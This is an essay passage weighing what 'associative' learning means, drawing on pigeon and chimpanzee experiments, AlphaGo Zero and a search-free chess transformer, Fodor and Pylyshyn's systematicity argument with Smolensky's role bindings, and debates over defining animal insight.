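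People learn categories based on one feature much faster than categories that combine two. *Categorization* describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which eight pigeons learned the one-feature kind and eight learned the combined kind, with no difference in speed. This supports Turner and Wasserman's conclusion that pigeons do not use rules on such tasks, although Turner and Wasserman tested only one associative model and no rival models.

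Wasserman told the university that artificial intelligence uses "the same system or an equivalent system" as the pigeon. That is reasonable as a claim about error correction, but it goes too far as a claim about what pigeons and AI systems store. Turner and Wasserman gave their model a map of widths and tilts, so it only had to learn links from the map to the buttons. The networks that learned modular addition also had to learn how to arrange the numbers.

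### What search adds at Go and chess

A different objection to Lind's examples from Go and chess is that the programs search ahead. The Go program, whose 2016 paper has "tree search" in its title, and the chess program AlphaZero both use the rules of the game to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Lind writes that associative models, including those from artificial intelligence, cannot simulate different outcomes mentally, so by his own description these programs do something that association does not. The video-game program he cites is a better example, because it learned the value of each action and chose between actions without searching ahead.

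AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, combines learning with search. Its network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search starts from the current position and follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After many repetitions, the program plays the move it has explored most. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the search's move preferences and the game's winner.

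Silver and colleagues measured the finished program on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

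Search added 2,130 points, so the network's trained responses explain only part of the program's strength. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the program that had used search to beat Fan Hui. A defender of Lind could fairly say that trained responses to positions are enough for very strong play.

A chess network published in 2024 supports that defence. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million connections on positions from ten million games. It learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, as estimated by Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead. To play, the transformer estimates these chances itself and chooses the move with the highest. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs.

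This shows that a program can play chess very well without searching during the game. It does not show that a program can acquire the skill without search, because Stockfish had already searched the training positions. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from search. In both cases, gradual correction turned the results of looking ahead into quick responses, much as a person's long calculations might become a habit with practice.

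A network that runs no search program may still look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could read a move two turns ahead from the internal activity of another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, with 92% accuracy on selected puzzles. They also found that when they changed the activity connected with future moves, it affected the network's choice of move. So the lack of a separate search procedure does not settle whether a network chooses its moves by association.

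### Audrey, Max and the order of thoughts

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a theory of the mind should explain why anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. Their argument is about what a mind stores, regardless of the rule it used to learn.

A system of symbols easily explains why someone who can think a thought about Audrey and Max can also think it with the names swapped. If "Audrey" and "Max" are separate parts, and a rule lets any name fill either place, the same rule produces both thoughts. A network where one unit stands for each complete thought could have a unit for one of these thoughts and not the other. Links between the units don't help, because a link makes one thought tend to bring up another but doesn't build either thought out of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network with both units, but they objected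 that the theory would then accommodate the pattern without explaining it.

They also anticipated the reply that a network might contain parts and rules for combining them. They argued that such a network merely implements a system of symbols, as a computer chip implements a program, and that the symbols, not the network, explain the pattern. Defenders of networks therefore seem to have to either leave the pattern unexplained or agree with their critics.

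Paul Smolensky suggested a way for networks to represent who did what. Let Audrey be the list (1, 0) and Max be (0, 1). Adding the two lists gives (1, 1) in either order, so the sum loses the difference between the thoughts. Now give each role a list too, with (1, 0) for the person who did wrong and (0, 1) for the person wronged. Multiplying each name by its role and adding the results gives a grid:

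grid = sum over people of name × roleᵀ

| Thought | Sum of the names | Grid, row by row | Grid × "person wronged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey wronged Max | (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), which is Max |
| Max wronged Audrey | (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 0), which is Audrey |

Simplified attention uses this same operation to link keys to values. An associationist can call each product a link between a name and a role. A defender of structure can answer that the roles provide what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from symbols, since any name can fill any role.

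The grid need not behave exactly like a system of symbols. If the lists for different roles overlap, a query for the person wronged returns a mixture of Max and Audrey, and the network may make mistakes that a perfect symbol system would not. Real networks may therefore only approximate the structure. In Llama3-70B, for instance, the attention heads that represented a word's role also carried some information about the word itself.

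Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation remains, because a network can be systematic but its design does not guarantee that it will be. Li and Webb's small transformers relied on word-to-pattern links when the vocabulary was small and on roles when it was large, so for those networks the variety of the training data is part of the explanation. Kenneth Aizawa has objected that symbol systems are not guaranteed to be systematic either, since someone could write rules that allow "Audrey wronged Max" and forbid "Max wronged Audrey". If he is right, both sides still need to explain why the mind has more general rules that allow both sentences.

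Calling a network an implementation also doesn't explain how it acquired the roles. Gradual correction could have built them, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if it succeeds, counts only against associative storage.

### Association as one candidate among others

Researchers who study animals usually cannot inspect what their subjects have stored, so they compare explanations by the behaviour each one predicts. Heyes (2011), in *Simple minds*, defends associative explanations but denies that they should be accepted by default. She names two opposite errors. "Association-blindness" is the failure to consider that association might explain intelligent behaviour, and "simple-mindedness" is the assumption that an associative explanation is right whenever it fits.

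Her main example is an experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues on six female chimpanzees. Each chose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned a piece of banana each for her and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other earned a piece only for her. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often, but chose at random when there was no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

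Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. Each chimpanzee heard the paper rustle just before she ate, so the sound could have become rewarding in itself, like an animal trainer's click. Choosing the shared reward produced the sound twice. This would explain why the chimpanzees preferred the shared reward, even if they had no concern for their partners, and why the preference disappeared when nobody next door was unwrapping anything.

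If chimpanzees care about others' needs, they might favour relatives and close companions. If, as Heyes suggests, the sound of paper being unwrapped is their reward, it shouldn't matter who the partner is. Horner and colleagues looked for favouritism and found none, which favours Heyes's explanation, though she grants that their measure may have been too coarse to detect it. She proposes another test, in which a chimpanzee hears rustling from the next enclosure but can see that her partner received nothing. The preference should persist only if the sound itself is the reward.

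Heyes finds no good justification for the principle that people often cite when they favour association by default. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated it in the 1890s: behaviour shouldn't be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Large brains use a lot of energy, which might make complex reasoning rare, but the same argument favours reasoning as an explanation in a species that has a large brain. Simplicity doesn't decide the matter either, because an explanation with fewer kinds of process may need more repetitions of them or a larger memory. Lind's concern that researchers neglect association is therefore justified, but it doesn't give them a reason to favour association once they are considering it.

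Heyes also rejects the idea that associative explanations leave out the mind. Modern associative theories treat learning as a change in the animal's mind that may not show in behaviour, and they give memory and attention important roles. She distinguishes associative links, which connect "thin" representations such as traces of a sound or a taste, from reasoning that applies explicit rules to abstract representations.

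That contrast concerns storage and use, but some of Heyes's evidence about people concerns the learning rule. She cites brain-imaging studies that identify associative learning by a signal of prediction error. If that signal were enough to make learning associative, every network trained by gradient descent would be associative, including one that had learned to apply abstract rules. A prediction error shows how a learner corrects itself, but it is much weaker evidence about whether what it learns is thin.

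The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2011 that this kind of overlap had put the distinction between association and cognition in crisis. Comparative psychologists had traditionally accepted a cognitive explanation only after ruling out associative ones, yet recent models met the usual criteria for both. Researchers can draw the line by the parts of a model, such as links or propositions, or by how animals perform on particular tests. Buckner thought that neither method was enough alone, and that researchers should use each to revise the other.

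Buckner's point explains why the same network can seem to support both sides. The induction head can be described in terms of weights and error corrections, or as a procedure for finding what followed the current word when it appeared earlier, and both descriptions can be true. They conflict only when they predict different behaviour, as they do for a network asked to copy a pair of words that never occurred together in training.

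### Insight defined as what association leaves over

"Insight" has the opposite problem when researchers define it by excluding association. Shupe traces much current practice to the zoologist William Thorpe, who in 1956 defined insight learning as "the sudden production of a new adaptive response not arrived at by ...". Animal researchers generally read this definition as excluding association.

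One of Shupe's two objections is that a definition shouldn't rule out a theory in advance. Some psychologists explain human insight by associations in memory that gradually connect distant ideas without the person noticing. They may be wrong, but we can't find out by using a definition that already excludes their theory.

The definition is also too broad. Shupe imagines a tall person who, because of a recent back injury, can no longer reach a box of pancake mix on a high shelf. After some thought, the person stands on a chair for the first time and knocks the box down with a cane. The solution is new, prompt and effective, and did not come from trial and error, so it meets Thorpe's criteria. But the person was never really stuck and had no "aha" experience, and psychologists who study people would not call it insight.

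Shupe thinks some animals meet Thorpe's criteria. Rooks, for example, have dropped stones into a narrow tube of water to raise the level until they could reach a floating worm. But Ghirlanda and Lind argued in 2017 that such experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning, not causal understanding.

Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who studies animal cognition, doubts that it is useful to ask whether animals have insight. According to Shupe, Shettleworth considers insight an everyday notion that researchers mistake for a single mental capacity. She recommends studying the processes behind sudden solutions separately, as biologists have done with language. They now study components such as vocal learning in songbirds rather than simply asking whether animals have language.

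Shupe agrees, and suggests that most supposed cases of animal insight are better described as means-end reasoning, in which an animal takes an intermediate step because it understands how the step serves its goal. This description is an improvement because it leads to tests such as Cook and Fowler's choice between a flat box and a spiked one. But Shupe also writes that means-end reasoning can't be merely associative, since otherwise it would not be reasoning. An experiment can check this claim if "merely associative" means that the animal responds only to its present surroundings. If the phrase instead means that the ability came from associative learning, we still have to decide whether a structure built by association counts as association.

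### How either claim can become impossible to refute

If "associative" describes everything that gradient descent produces, then the circles in the arithmetic networks, the induction head and any procedure discovered in future all qualify by definition. Calling a network associative then cannot be wrong, so it doesn't help predict how well the network's learning will transfer, how it will fail, or what researchers will find inside it.

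Associative theories are stronger when they rule out some outcomes. The review *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes such a test by Soto and Wasserman. Pigeons first learned responses to individual objects, with objects from the same category assigned to different responses. The researchers then dropped half the trials, so that all the remaining objects in a category shared a response. The birds already knew these responses, so they made few errors. If errors drive learning, these birds should have learned little about what the objects in a category had in common, and should have done worse on new objects than birds that started with the second stage. If birds learn shared features just by noticing them, the first stage should not have put them at this disadvantage. According to the review, the results are direct evidence that errors drive this kind of learning.

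The claim that an animal lacks insight can become just as empty. Every adult animal has a history of rewards, and an observer can nearly always find something in it that resembles part of the solution. If any such resemblance ruled out insight, no performance could qualify, and the more carefully researchers recorded an animal's past, the more certain they would be that it lacked insight. A useful definition therefore has to state which experience counts against insight. Practice at the whole solution clearly does, but experience with the separate parts is different, because an animal needs some prior knowledge in order to reorganise it.

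Applying the three senses of "associative" separately gives a more informative answer:

| Learner | Learning rule | What it stores | How it chooses an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Wasserman's model pigeon | Associative | Associative: links from widths and tilts to buttons | Associative: similar patterns prompt similar responses |
| Network for modular addition | Associative | Structured: numbers arranged on circles | Combines the two positions |
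| Induction head | Associative | Structured: a circuit for finding what came next | Partly associative: a matching cue retrieves a word |
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | Associative, with targets from a search program | Not known | Compares its estimates for the legal moves |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | Associative, with targets from its own search | Not fully known | Not associative: explores continuations using the rules |

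The first column is the same for every learner because they all correct errors gradually, so gradual correction cannot explain their differences. A structure built by association counts as association if the word refers to how it was built. But the circles don't count if the word refers to what the learner stores, because separate links from each number to each answer could not do what the circles do.

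This removes part of Lind's paradox. When computer scientists credit error-driven learning for a Go program's strength and animal researchers doubt that an ape chooses a tool by association alone, they are talking about different things. Lind's criticism still applies to anyone who concludes from an animal's flexible behaviour that it cannot have learned by association. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by gradual error correction, and even without search it played Go at the level of a program that had beaten a professional.
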